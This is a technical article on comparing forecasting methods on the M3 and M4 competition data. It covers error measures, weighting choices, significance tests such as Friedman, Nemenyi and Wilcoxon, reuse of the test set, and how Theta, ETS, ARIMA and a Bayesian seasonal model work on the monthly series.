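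The per-series averages are close to Hyndman's figures but don't always match them. For Theta, part of the remaining difference comes from the monthly series, where Smyl and colleagues recalculated the error as 13.89%, compared with the published 13.83%. Yapar and colleagues also noticed that Theta's stored forecasts give errors slightly larger than the published errors at some horizons and on some groups of series.

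The choice of weights also affects comparisons between methods. ForecastPro's lead over ForecastX is 0.30 percentage points in the published totals but only 0.03 in Hyndman's recalculation. ForecastX is better on the yearly series and worse on the monthly ones, so it benefits when the yearly series count for twice as much.

The order reverses in one case. Yapar and colleagues tested two versions of their ATA method, a form of exponential smoothing in which the weight on the newest value shrinks as the history grows. One version forecasts a constant level and the other adds a trend.

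| sMAPE | Yearly | Monthly | All series, pooled | All series, per-series average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA, level only | 18.00 | 14.49 | 13.77 | 13.56 |
| ATA with trend | 16.78 | 15.33 | 14.09 | 13.50 |

The level-only version has a clearly lower pooled average error, while the version with a trend has a slightly lower per-series average error. Whichever overall average a company looked at, the trend would suit it if its series were mostly yearly but not if they were monthly.

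Weighting every series equally is not neutral either, because the average then depends on which series the organisers collected. By the International Institute of Forecasters' counts, demographic series are 13.8% of the collection, mainly because 245 of the 645 yearly series are demographic. They account for only 10.6% of the forecasts. Anyone comparing an all-series M3 score with a published one should check that both use the same weights, though this is unnecessary for the monthly set.

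### Means and medians

The mean is sensitive to a few very large errors, so some researchers prefer the median. M3's five measures, as listed by the University of Nicosia, include both sMAPE, which is a mean, and the median symmetric percentage error. Hyndman and Koehler note in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that in 1992 Armstrong and Collopy recommended the median percentage error, and the median and geometric mean of errors relative to a benchmark. Robert Fildes made similar recommendations that year.

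With medians the order of the calculation matters even when no cells are empty.

| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Series B | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Series C | 2 | 3 | 13 | 6 |

The median of the nine cells, 3, describes a typical forecast, while the median of the three row means, 4, describes a typical series. The three column medians are 1, 3 and 9, with a mean of 4.3, and the mean of all the cells is 4.7. Anyone who reports a "median MASE" should therefore explain which values the median was taken over.

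A median also ignores how large the worst errors are. If the 13 in the table became 1,300, none of these medians would change. This keeps one absurd score from distorting a comparison, but it also hides an occasional disastrous forecast. Reporting both the mean and the median, as M3 did, at least shows when the two disagree.

### Ratios to a benchmark

The M4 organisers wanted a single ranking based on both sMAPE and MASE. One is a percentage and the other a multiple of the scale, so adding them directly would make no sense. They first divided each by the score of Naive2 and then averaged the two ratios, calling the result the overall weighted average (OWA):

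$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

Naive2 has an OWA of 1 by definition, and lower is better. In the quarterly worked example, the method's sMAPE is about 5% above Naive2's and its MASE about 2% above, so its OWA is 1.03. Unlike MASE alone, the OWA shows whether a method beat the benchmark, but it can hide opposite results on the two measures. A method that is 10% better than Naive2 on sMAPE and 10% worse on MASE also gets an OWA of 1.

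The sMAPE and MASE in this formula are averages over the whole collection, so the division comes after the averaging. Dividing for each series before averaging can lead to a different conclusion, as these two invented series show.

| | Method's MASE | Naive2's MASE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Series B | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The ratio of the averages is 1.00, so the method appears no better than Naive2. The average of the ratios is 0.92, and their geometric mean, the square root of 0.50 × 1.33, is 0.82. Series B has more influence on the ratio of the averages because its errors are larger. The other two measures depend only on the proportional change in error on each series.

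The leaderboard of GiftEval, a benchmark used to compare many pre-trained models, divides a model's score on each task by the score of the seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the tasks. A task is a data set at a given frequency and range of horizons, so a data set with tens of thousands of series can have the same weight as one with a few.

One advantage of the geometric mean is that the choice of benchmark cannot change the ranking. Suppose method R has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks, and method S has errors of 2 and 2. Both methods have a geometric mean error of 2, and they remain tied when their errors on each task are divided by those of any benchmark.

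| | Mean ratio, benchmark errors 1 and 4 | Mean ratio, benchmark errors 4 and 1 | Geometric mean, either benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method R | 1.00 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Method S | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

By the arithmetic mean of the ratios, R wins with the first benchmark and S wins with the second. By the geometric mean, they tie with both. The geometric mean of the ratios equals the method's geometric mean error divided by the benchmark's, so changing the benchmark multiplies every method's result by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the OWA, changing the benchmark also leaves the rankings by relative sMAPE and relative MASE unchanged, but it can change the ranking by their sum. A benchmark with a relatively low MASE gives differences in MASE more influence on that ranking.

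### Breaking the average down

A single average can hide the fact that different methods suit different horizons or kinds of series. In the published M3 results, for example, ForecastPro has a lower error than Theta on the seasonal series (9.45% against 9.84%) but a higher error on the non-seasonal ones (15.09% against 14.62%). Yapar and colleagues list 862 series as seasonal and 2,141 as non-seasonal, and Theta's lead in the overall average depends on that proportion.

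Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024), in *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, compared six classical methods with NHITS, a neural network trained on many series together. They used 99,140 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from M3, M4 and a tourism forecasting competition, and broke down the errors by horizon and by series. NHITS had the lowest average sMAPE overall, but one step ahead it was about level with Theta and ETS (automatic exponential smoothing). Its advantage appeared at the longest horizon. NHITS beat Theta on only about half of the series, so its average was better because it won by larger margins than it lost by.

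Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) ran a larger comparison in *ModelRadar*, testing 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series with forecasts 12 months or 4 quarters ahead. NHITS again had the lowest average error, with ETS second, but other methods did better on several parts of the data.

| Part of the data | Best on average sMAPE |
|---|---|
| All series | NHITS |
| First horizon | ETS and Theta |
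| Last horizon | NHITS |
| Seasonal series | NHITS |
| Non-seasonal series | NHITS |
| Series with a stable level | Theta |
| Series without a stable level | NHITS |
| Hard series | Simple exponential smoothing |

They also measured each method's error on its worst 10% of series, which they call expected shortfall. ETS did poorly by this measure despite its good average. LightGBM, which builds its forecasts from many small decision trees, had a poor average but came second to NHITS on its worst series. A planner who could tolerate many moderate errors but not a few huge ones might therefore prefer LightGBM to ETS.

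The results by horizon are the most useful of these for choosing a method, since users know in advance how far ahead they need to forecast. The "hard" series are the 10% on which the seasonal naive forecast had the largest errors in the test period, so nobody could identify them when making the forecast. This definition also favours methods that ignore the seasonal pattern, such as simple exponential smoothing, because it selects series on which last year's values were a bad guide to this year's. In 2024, with a cutoff of 5% and somewhat different data, NHITS was still slightly ahead on the hard series.

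The same problem affects the results on anomalies, which Cerqueira and colleagues define as actual values outside the seasonal naive forecast's 99% interval. ETS, Theta and a few other methods handled these values better than NHITS. This is a reason to be careful with NHITS where unexpected values can do serious harm, but users can't tell from it when to switch methods.

These breakdowns also depend on the weights. M4 supplies about 95% of the series in both comparisons, and the M3 monthly series less than 2%, so the findings are mostly about M4. *ModelRadar* uses per-series averages for most of its results but pools the individual forecasts for its anomaly results. Monthly series make up 67% of the series and 86% of the forecasts, so pooling shifts weight toward them by a similar amount as in M3.

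A breakdown is more practical if it uses only the history. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, used auto-mutual information to measure how strongly each value in a series depends on the value a given number of months earlier. This measure also detects dependence that an ordinary correlation would miss. At each horizon from 1 to 18 months, Catt calculated it for 47,992 monthly M4 series and used it to divide them into ten equal groups. The table shows the median MASE in the two extreme groups, averaged over the horizons. N-BEATS is a neural network and a predecessor of NHITS.

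| Method | Weakest dependence | Strongest dependence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 0.731 | 0.516 | −29% |
| N-BEATS | 0.780 | 0.490 | −37% |

ETS has the lower median error where the future depends only weakly on the past, and N-BEATS has the lower median error where the dependence is stronger. The differences are much clearer between groups than between individual series, for which the rank correlation between dependence and accuracy was only 0.11 for ETS and 0.13 for N-BEATS. Catt explains that each cell of the table contains one forecast error, which is mostly noise, whereas the median of several thousand cells is stable.

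The seasonal naive forecast showed the opposite pattern, with a higher MASE on the series with stronger dependence. Catt attributes this to the scale, which is small on strongly seasonal series. The plain naive forecast, scored the same way, did not show this reversal. A method's MASE can therefore differ between two kinds of series partly because the scale differs, so it is safer to compare methods within each group than one method across groups.

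## Deciding whether one method is better than another

Two methods rarely have exactly the same average error, so almost every comparison produces a winner. But another score may favour the other method, and a small lead may be due to luck in which series the collection contains.

### When the scores disagree

Hyndman recalculated three scores for all 3,003 M3 series. The table shows seven of the original entries, including three versions of the commercial program Autobox.

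| Entry | sMAPE | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 17.42 | 1.39 |
| ForecastPro | 13.06 | 18.00 | 1.47 |
| ForecastX | 13.09 | 17.35 | 1.42 |
| B-J automatic | 13.72 | 19.13 | 1.54 |
| Autobox 2 | 13.82 | 18.23 | 1.51 |
| Autobox 1 | 15.20 | 20.36 | 1.69 |
| Autobox 3 | 15.46 | 19.31 | 1.57 |

ForecastPro has a lower sMAPE than ForecastX but a higher MAPE and MASE. The relative difference is only 0.2% on sMAPE, but about 3.5% on each of the other two. These figures favor ForecastX overall, although anyone who looked only at sMAPE would choose ForecastPro.

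sMAPE and MASE can rank two methods differently because sMAPE measures an error relative to the level of the series, while MASE measures it relative to how much the series used to change (its scale). Suppose series A is near 1,000 and has a scale of 10, and series B is near 100 and has a scale of 20. Two methods each make one forecast per series, and all four forecasts are too high.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Mean sMAPE | Mean MASE |
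|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 10 | 16 | 7.9% | 0.90 |
| Method Q | 6 | 20 | 9.4% | 0.80 |

Errors on series A hardly affect sMAPE because they are tiny compared with 1,000, but they raise MASE a lot because the series had previously changed by only 10. P therefore scores better on sMAPE, and Q scores better on MASE.

Something similar happens between the yearly and monthly series in M3. The next table shows how much each group contributes to the overall average, calculated from the results Smyl and colleagues report for R's version of Theta.

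| Group | Share of series | Share of total sMAPE | Share of total MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21% | 28% | 42% |
| Quarterly | 25% | 18% | 20% |
| Monthly | 48% | 52% | 29% |
| Other | 6% | 2% | 9% |

The yearly forecasts run six years ahead, but MASE scales their errors by the average change over a single year, so yearly MASE values are high. A method that does well on yearly series therefore gains more on MASE than on sMAPE, so ForecastX's advantage on them probably explains much of the reversal. The difference in MAPE may instead come from a few ForecastPro forecasts that were far too high.

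The leader can also depend on the score within a single group of series. Among the original entrants, Theta has the lowest error on the quarterly series by both sMAPE and MASE. On the monthly series, Smyl and colleagues find that Theta leads on sMAPE and ForecastPro on MASE. On the yearly series, RBF leads on sMAPE and Robust-Trend on MASE. On the "other" series, ARARMA leads on sMAPE and Autobox 2 on MASE.

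sMAPE is a reasonable choice for positive quantities if an error of 10% matters about equally on a large series and a small one. MASE suits mixed collections, especially those with zeros or negative values, if an error matters more on a series that is normally steady. A company that knows what a unit of error costs on each product should use neither. It can multiply the absolute errors by those costs and add them up.

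Reporting both scores makes sense when comparing a new method with the M3 entrants, or when a collection mixes several kinds of series. If one method does better on both, the result probably doesn't depend on how the scores weight the series. If the scores rank the methods differently, results for each group of series will often show why. Testers should also choose their main score before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their own method.

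### Ranks and the Friedman test

Open Forecasting's *Accuracy of forecasting methods* simulates the errors of four methods on 100 series to show how easily chance can make one method look better than another. Methods 1 and 3 are equally good by construction, each with a true mean and median error of 1. In the sample, chance alone gives method 1 the lower mean (0.999 against 1.003) and method 3 the lower median (1.008 against 1.012).

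A statistical test estimates the p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The Diebold–Mariano test compares two methods over many periods of one series. For many series with a few forecasts each, the usual procedure starts by ranking the methods on each series. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) describes this procedure for machine learning, where data sets take the place of series.

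The tester first ranks the methods on each series, with 1 for the most accurate, and gives tied methods the average of their ranks. The tester then averages each method's ranks over all the series. Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a program that sorts cases into categories with decision trees, on 14 data sets. One version uses default settings, one tunes the setting $m$, one tunes the setting $cf$, and the last tunes both.

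| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.143 |
| Tuned $cf$ | 2.893 |
| Tuned $m$ | 2.000 |
| Both tuned | 1.964 |

If the versions were equally good, each would have an average rank close to 2.5. The Friedman test measures how far the average ranks $R_j$ of $k$ methods on $N$ series depart from that common value:

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

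Here the result is 9.28. If the four versions were equally good, it would exceed 7.81 only 5% of the time, so some of them probably differ. The test doesn't identify which ones.

### Comparing pairs of methods

One way to find the differences is the Nemenyi test, which declares two methods different if their average ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

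The multiplier $q$ grows with the number of methods because there are more pairs to compare. For four methods at the 5% level it is 2.569, which gives a critical difference of 1.25. The best and worst versions of C4.5 are 1.18 apart in average rank, so no pair differs significantly under the Nemenyi test. The Friedman test did find a difference among the versions, but the Nemenyi test can detect only large differences with so few data sets.

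The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two methods without using the scores of any others. It takes the difference between the two methods' scores on each series, ranks these differences by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. In Demšar's example, the version with tuned $m$ has a rank sum of 93 for its wins over the default version and 12 for its losses. With 14 data sets, the difference is significant because the smaller sum is no more than 21. A large win counts for more than a small one, but only through its rank, so one very large difference can't decide the result. The sign test is simpler and uses only the number of wins.

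Testing many pairs produces false alarms. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would be significant at the 5% level by luck. Holm's correction sets stricter thresholds, comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, until a p-value is above its threshold. Demšar compares the three tuned versions with the default, using p-values calculated from the average ranks.

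| Version compared with the default | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both tuned | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Tuned $m$ | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Tuned $cf$ | 0.607 | 0.050 |

The first two differences are significant and the third is not. Testing only the three planned comparisons allows looser thresholds than testing all six possible pairs, which is a good reason to decide beforehand which comparisons matter.

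Smyl and colleagues ranked the methods by MASE on each M3 series, then applied the Friedman test, followed by Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. Their Bayesian smoothing model was significantly better than every method they compared it with, including the original M3 entrants.

With this many series, even tiny differences become significant. For two methods on the 1,428 monthly series, the critical difference is 0.05, which a method reaches by winning on about 53% of them. A user would hardly notice this advantage if the wins and losses were of similar size. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two methods are equal. In Open Forecasting's simulation, the Nemenyi test showed no significant difference between methods 2 and 4, although their true medians were 1.2 and 1.

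These tests also assume that the series are independent. Many economic series respond to the same recessions and booms, so 1,428 of them contain less information than 1,428 unrelated series would. The p-values for M3 are therefore probably too small.

### How the other methods affect the result

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against the Nemenyi test because its result for two methods depends on which others are in the comparison. In one of their examples, methods A and B each win on 10 of 20 data sets by the same margin, so neither is better overall. They then add three other methods. On the data sets where B beats A, all three rank between them. On those where A beats B, two rank above both and the third ranks below both. The mean ranks of A and B then differ by 1.5, which is more than the critical difference of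 1.4, so the test finds a significant difference between them.

The same thing happens with real results. Benavoli and colleagues used results for seven classifiers on 54 data sets and compared one pair within every group of four that included the pair. The pair differed significantly in seven of the ten groups. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for this pair whichever other classifiers are present.

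Holm's correction brings back some of this dependence, because its thresholds depend on the number of pairs and on their p-values. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) used Wilcoxon tests with this correction on 108 data sets. When they replaced one classifier, the average ranks of two others changed order and the difference between those two became significant. A researcher can exploit this by including weaker variants of a favoured method, because the method usually beats them and its average rank improves.

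Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend showing results for each pair of methods, including the average difference in accuracy and the number of wins. Neither figure changes when other methods are added to the comparison.

### Statistical tests of the M3 conclusions

The M3 organisers drew their conclusions from tables of averages, without significance tests. *The M3 Competition: Statistical Tests of the Results* (Koning, Franses and colleagues, 2005) later tested those conclusions. Its co-authors included Michèle Hibon, who had written the original M3 paper with Makridakis. The 2005 paper used two tests based on ranks, which *Predicting Default Probabilities for Stress Tests* (2022) identifies as multiple comparisons with the mean and with the best (MCB). Open Forecasting describes MCB as equivalent to the Nemenyi test.

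Researchers still use MCB and usually present it as a plot of average ranks. In *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024), for instance, a shaded band marks the confidence interval of the best method, and any method outside the band is significantly worse.

Koning and colleagues found that the M3 methods differed significantly in accuracy. They confirmed the organisers' conclusion that more complex methods were not more accurate. Unlike the organisers, they considered it unproven that a combination of forecasts is more accurate than the methods it combines, and found significant agreement among the accuracy measures.

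Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, disputed both points. The M3 combination averaged three extrapolation methods, and its error was 4.7% lower than the typical error of the three. Armstrong wrote that Koning and colleagues had instead tested whether the combination beat the best of the three. That comparison is useful only to forecasters who know in advance which method will be best, and they rarely do. Armstrong also listed 30 comparisons from before M3 in which combining reduced the error by an average of 12.5% compared with the typical component.

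Armstrong is right that these are different questions. The typical component is the better benchmark for someone who can't tell which method to trust, but Koning and colleagues' finding still matters to someone with good reason to prefer one of the three methods. "Not proven" doesn't mean that combining failed, although Armstrong feared practitioners would read it that way.

Both sides can be right on the second point. In Hyndman's table, the rankings by sMAPE and MASE have a correlation of 0.89, yet every entry except Theta swaps ranks with an adjacent one. Two measures can separate good methods from poor ones in the same way but rank close competitors differently. Armstrong and Collopy had earlier found that the choice of measure mattered most when there were few series.

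Armstrong concludes that researchers should stop reporting significance tests and instead give the size of each difference, with confidence intervals and replications. This goes too far if it leads people to ignore chance, but a confidence interval accounts for chance and also shows whether a difference is large enough to matter. Suppose one method's sMAPE is on average 0.2 points lower than another's across the 1,428 M3 monthly series, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error is $6/\sqrt{1428}$, or about 0.16, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. The first method may be up to half a point better, or it may be slightly worse.

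### Average ranks against average scores

A method can win on most series and still have the worse average. Long, Bergmeir and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing*, compared two samplers, which are algorithms that estimate a Bayesian model by drawing random parameter values. The new sampler is much faster than the original and fits a slightly modified version of the same smoothing model. The table compares the original with the version of the new sampler that lets the error size vary with the level of the series. The overall means come from the averages for each group of series.

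| All 3,003 series | Slower sampler | Faster sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank, MSIS at 90% | 1.34 | 1.66 |
| Mean MSIS at 90% | 8.70 | 8.44 |
| Average rank, MSIS at 98% | 1.17 | 1.83 |
| Mean MSIS at 98% | 15.89 | 14.29 |

The slower sampler has the better average rank at both levels (Wilcoxon p = 0.003 at 90% and p < 0.000001 at 98%), but the faster sampler has the better mean at both levels and within every group except the monthly series.

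Long and colleagues give two reasons. Monthly series make up about half of M3, so they dominate the ranks, and ranks don't reflect the size of a win. The first reason can't fully explain the result at the 98% level. With only two methods, an average rank of 1.17 means that the slower sampler won on about 83% of the series. Even if it won on every monthly series, it must also have won on at least two-thirds of the rest, where its mean is worse, so the size of the wins must matter a great deal.

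The most likely explanation is the width of the intervals. Long and colleagues note that the faster sampler's intervals tend to be wider. On a series where every actual value falls inside both methods' intervals, the narrower intervals score slightly better. When a value falls outside the narrower intervals, the penalty at the 98% level is 100 times its distance from the interval, so a few such series can outweigh many small gains.

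The quarterly worked example shows the same effect at the 95% level. When both sets of intervals contain every actual value, the narrow set has an MSIS of 2.00 and the wide set 3.07. Suppose this happens on eight series out of ten. On the other two, the narrow set misses the actual value by 2 units in each of three quarters, which raises its MSIS to 10.0, while the wide set misses none. The narrow set then has the lower score on 80% of the series but the higher mean, 3.6 against 3.07.

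The mean score is more useful to someone who is affected by the total error across all series. The average rank is more useful to someone who will forecast one new series and wants the method more likely to do better on it. It also limits the influence of any series with a very small scale. But interval forecasts are meant to guard against rare large errors, and the average rank can fail to reflect most of the harm those errors do.

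### Using one test set for 25 years

The M3 test values have long been public, and Smyl and colleagues say M3 has been the standard forecasting benchmark for decades. Researchers have therefore scored, adjusted and rescored methods on it many times, and each attempt is another chance for a method to score well by luck.

To see how much this could matter, suppose many new methods are exactly as good as Theta on the M3 monthly series. Suppose also that each method's sMAPE differs from Theta's only by chance, independently of the other methods, with a standard error of 0.16 points, as in the earlier example.

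| Equally good methods tried | Expected lead of the luckiest over Theta |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 points |
| 10 | 0.25 points |
| 100 | 0.40 points |

The real effect is probably smaller, because new methods often resemble each other and make similar errors. Still, several published improvements over Theta on these series are only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so luck and selection could account for part of them.

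This can happen without anyone cheating, because researchers are more likely to publish a method that beats the old results than one that doesn't, and they tend to build on designs that have already done well on M3. Holm's correction can't fix this because it adjusts only for the comparisons within one paper, not for unreported failed attempts.

Autobox had three entries in M3, which Hyndman says contests don't normally allow because it leads to overfitting on the test set. The three versions have sMAPE scores of 15.20%, 13.82% and 15.46%, with an average of 14.8%. Quoting only the best score makes the program look about one percentage point better than its average entry. Its developers had not seen the test values, so the individual scores are fair, but a user in 2000 would have had to choose a version without knowing which would do best. The gaps between the scores are large enough that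 version 2 may really be better, but testing that would require new data.

Fresh data is also the best check on newer methods. A researcher can fix every detail of a method, including how it chooses its settings, and then score it once on series not used to develop it. If the method leads on M3 but not on the new series, its lead probably came from luck or tuning to M3, unless the new series are very different from those in M3.

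## Automatic statistical programs on the M3 monthly series

A per-series program takes the history of one monthly series and returns 18 forecasts without human adjustment. It must estimate a seasonal pattern and a current level from as few as 48 values, and set how much of any past trend to carry forward. The best-known programs do this in quite different ways, yet their average sMAPEs on the M3 monthly series are within about 1.4 percentage points of each other.

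### Theta

Theta had the lowest average sMAPE of all the M3 entries. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016) set out its steps in *Models for optimising the theta method*. Theta first tests for seasonality by comparing the correlation between values 12 months apart with what chance alone could produce. If the series passes, Theta divides each value by a seasonal index, calculated from ratios to a moving average as in Naive2. Otherwise it leaves the data unchanged. In Fiorucci and colleagues' run, 780 of the 1,428 monthly series passed.

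Theta next fits a straight line, $A+Bt$, through the adjusted history $Y_t$ by least squares. It then builds a second series that departs from the line twice as far as the data do:

$$Z_t = 2Y_t-(A+Bt)$$

The line captures the long-term trend, and the second series exaggerates the short-term movements. Theta extends the line into the future and forecasts the second series with simple exponential smoothing, which keeps a running level,

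$$\ell_t = \alpha Z_t+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},$$

and uses the last level as the forecast for every horizon. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a weight near 1 makes the level follow the latest values closely. Theta averages the two forecasts and puts the seasonal pattern back.

The quarterly worked example has only eight values, too few for the seasonality test to detect the pattern, so the calculation assumes that the program seasonally adjusts them anyway, using Naive2's indices. The line through the adjusted values rises by 1.88 a quarter, and a smoothing weight of 0.9 is close to the best fit.

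| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 129.8 | 131.6 | 133.5 | 135.4 |
| Smoothed second series | 125.9 | 125.9 | 125.9 | 125.9 |
| Average of the two | 127.8 | 128.8 | 129.7 | 130.7 |
| Theta forecast, seasonal pattern restored | 112.9 | 130.6 | 153.3 | 119.5 |
| Actual value | 115 | 130 | 165 | 120 |

The mean absolute error is 3.7, against 5.9 for Naive2. Nearly all the improvement comes from the second, third and fourth quarters, where Naive2 misses the growth.

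Theta's inventors needed several pages of algebra to describe it. Hyndman and Billah (2001) showed in *Unmasking the Theta method* that its forecasts are equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with drift, meaning a smoothed level plus a constant amount per period:

$$\hat{Y}_{n+h}=\ell_n+hb,\qquad b=\tfrac{1}{2}B$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the smoothed level of the adjusted data. Theta averages two forecasts, one that rises by $B$ per period and one that is flat, so the average rises by $B/2$ per period, half the historical trend. In the example, that is 0.94 a quarter.

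### Automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA

ETS, short for error, trend and seasonality, is a family of exponential smoothing models that can include a trend and a seasonal pattern. In one member of the family, the forecast for the next month is

$$\hat{Y}_{t+1}=(\ell_t+\phi b_t)\,s_{t+1-m},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the level, $b_t$ the recent trend per month and $s_{t+1-m}$ the seasonal factor from the same month a year earlier. After each new value, the model updates all three by the same kind of weighted average as in simple smoothing. The damping factor $\phi$ shrinks the trend a little more at each step ahead. With $\phi=0.9$, an 18-month forecast includes only about 7.6 months' worth of the current trend.

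Other members leave out the trend or the seasonal pattern, or add the seasonal effect to the level instead of multiplying by it. The automatic version in R's forecast package fits the permitted combinations to each series and keeps the one with the lowest corrected Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AICc}=-2\ln L+2k+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the history under the fitted model, and $k$ is the number of quantities the program has estimated. The last two terms penalise complexity, particularly on short histories. For a damped-trend model with monthly seasonality, $k$ is about 18, and for simple exponential smoothing it is 3. The penalties for the two models are about 60 and 7 on a 48-month history, and about 42 and 6 on a 126-month history. The seasonal model must therefore fit much better before the program will choose it.

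Choosing a model for each series makes a large difference. ETS had an sMAPE of 15.54% when Smyl and colleagues used the same seasonal model with a trend for every monthly series, and 14.14% when the program chose a model for each one.

ARIMA models, the family behind the Box–Jenkins methodology, start from changes in the series. A popular one for monthly data, the airline model, takes the change since last month and subtracts the change between the same two months a year earlier. It explains what remains by the current random shock $\varepsilon_t$ and a few past ones:

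$$(Y_t-Y_{t-1})-(Y_{t-12}-Y_{t-13})=\varepsilon_t+\theta\varepsilon_{t-1}+\Theta\varepsilon_{t-12}+\theta\Theta\varepsilon_{t-13}$$

More general ARIMA models also include past values of the differenced series. The automatic version in the forecast package uses statistical tests to decide how many times to difference the data. It then searches over the number of past values and past shocks, again keeping the model with the lowest AICc. Differencing for the airline model uses up the first 13 months of data, which leaves 35 months in each of the shortest M3 monthly histories.

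### ForecastPro, ForecastX and Autobox

Much less is public about the commercial programs, so outsiders can't rebuild them, although they can rescore the forecasts the programs made for M3. The competition's list of entries describes ForecastPro and ForecastX as choosing among several kinds of model for each series, including exponential smoothing and Box–Jenkins models. Autobox fits Box–Jenkins models, with or without corrections for unusual events.

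Hyndman says that ForecastPro also produced the entry called B-J automatic, with its choice restricted to ARIMA models. On the monthly series, the published sMAPE was 13.85% for the full program and 14.80% for the restricted one, so being able to choose exponential smoothing apparently lowered the error by almost a percentage point. ETS has a similar lead over automatic ARIMA in R, so the gap probably comes more from the two families of models than from either piece of software.

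Nearly twenty years after the contest, Hyndman knew of no vendor that had published newer M3 results. The 2000 scores are therefore poor evidence of how accurately those companies' current programs forecast.

### Averages, aggregates and resampled histories

Several later programs improve on earlier ones by combining forecasts from existing models. The simplest averages the ETS and automatic ARIMA forecasts for each month.

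Suppose the actual value is 100 and two programs forecast 104 and 94. Their errors are 4 and 6, but the average forecast is 99, which is off by only 1. If they forecast 104 and 106, the average is off by 5. The absolute error of the average is never larger than the mean of the two absolute errors, but the average beats the better program only if the two err in opposite directions often enough.

The Multi Aggregation Prediction Algorithm (MAPA), which Kourentzes, Petropoulos and Trapero proposed in 2014, combines exponential smoothing models of the same series at different frequencies. It averages the monthly data over blocks of two months, three months and so on up to a year, and fits a model to each version. It then averages the estimated levels, trends and seasonal patterns across the versions and builds the forecast from those averages. Yearly blocks remove the seasonal pattern and much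 of the noise, which makes a slow trend easier to see, while the monthly version retains the seasonal detail. But a 48-month history yields only four yearly blocks, which leaves very little data for fitting the coarsest versions.

Bagged ETS, which Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez introduced in 2016, fits ETS to about a hundred plausible variants of a series and combines the forecasts. To make each variant, it splits the series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, resamples blocks of the remainder, and puts the parts back together. If a chance fluctuation in the original series would lead ETS to choose the wrong model, many of the variants won't contain that fluctuation.

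### The Bayesian seasonal model

The seasonal global trend model (SGT) of Smyl and colleagues keeps the level and the multiplicative seasonal pattern of exponential smoothing but changes the trend:

$$\hat{Y}_{t+1}=(\ell_t+\gamma\,\ell_t^{\,\rho})\,s_{t+1}$$

The series grows by the same amount each month if $\rho=0$ and by the same percentage if $\rho=1$. Values in between allow growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.2$, for example, a series grows by 2 a month (2%) when it is at 100 and by 4 a month (1%) when it reaches 400.

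SGT also allows more extreme errors than a normal distribution does, and lets their size increase with the level of the series. It draws many plausible sets of parameters instead of using a single best set, simulates future paths from the draws and takes the median.

To see which changes mattered, Smyl and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version of SGT, monthly series | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
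| Full model | 13.77 | 0.83 |
| Normally distributed errors | 13.86 | 0.84 |
| Error size independent of level | 13.87 | 0.83 |
| No global trend | 14.42 | 0.93 |

For point forecasts, the trend matters far more than the error distribution. But SGT has no other trend term, so the last row compares the curved trend with no trend. It doesn't show that a curved trend is better than a straight one on these series.

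Sampling SGT's parameters is slow. Using one processor core on the first 100 monthly series, Long and colleagues timed the original sampler at 164 seconds per series and their own at about 15. At those rates, all 1,428 series would take about 65 hours with the original sampler and 6 hours with the faster one. ETS would take about 14 minutes, based on Smyl and colleagues' timing of 0.58 seconds per series. The faster sampler makes SGT practical for a few hundred important products, but still awkward for a retailer that must forecast a million overnight.

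### The monthly scores

The table gives the average errors over months 1 to 18. The row for the faster sampler comes from Long and colleagues. The other rows come from Smyl and colleagues, who ran the R programs themselves and rescored the stored M3 forecasts.

| Program | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 14.98 | 0.88 |
| ETS | 14.14 | 0.86 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 13.91 | 0.84 |
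| Best M3 entrant on each score | 13.89 (Theta) | 0.85 (ForecastPro) |
| SGT | 13.77 | 0.83 |
| SGT, faster sampler | 13.76 | 0.82 |
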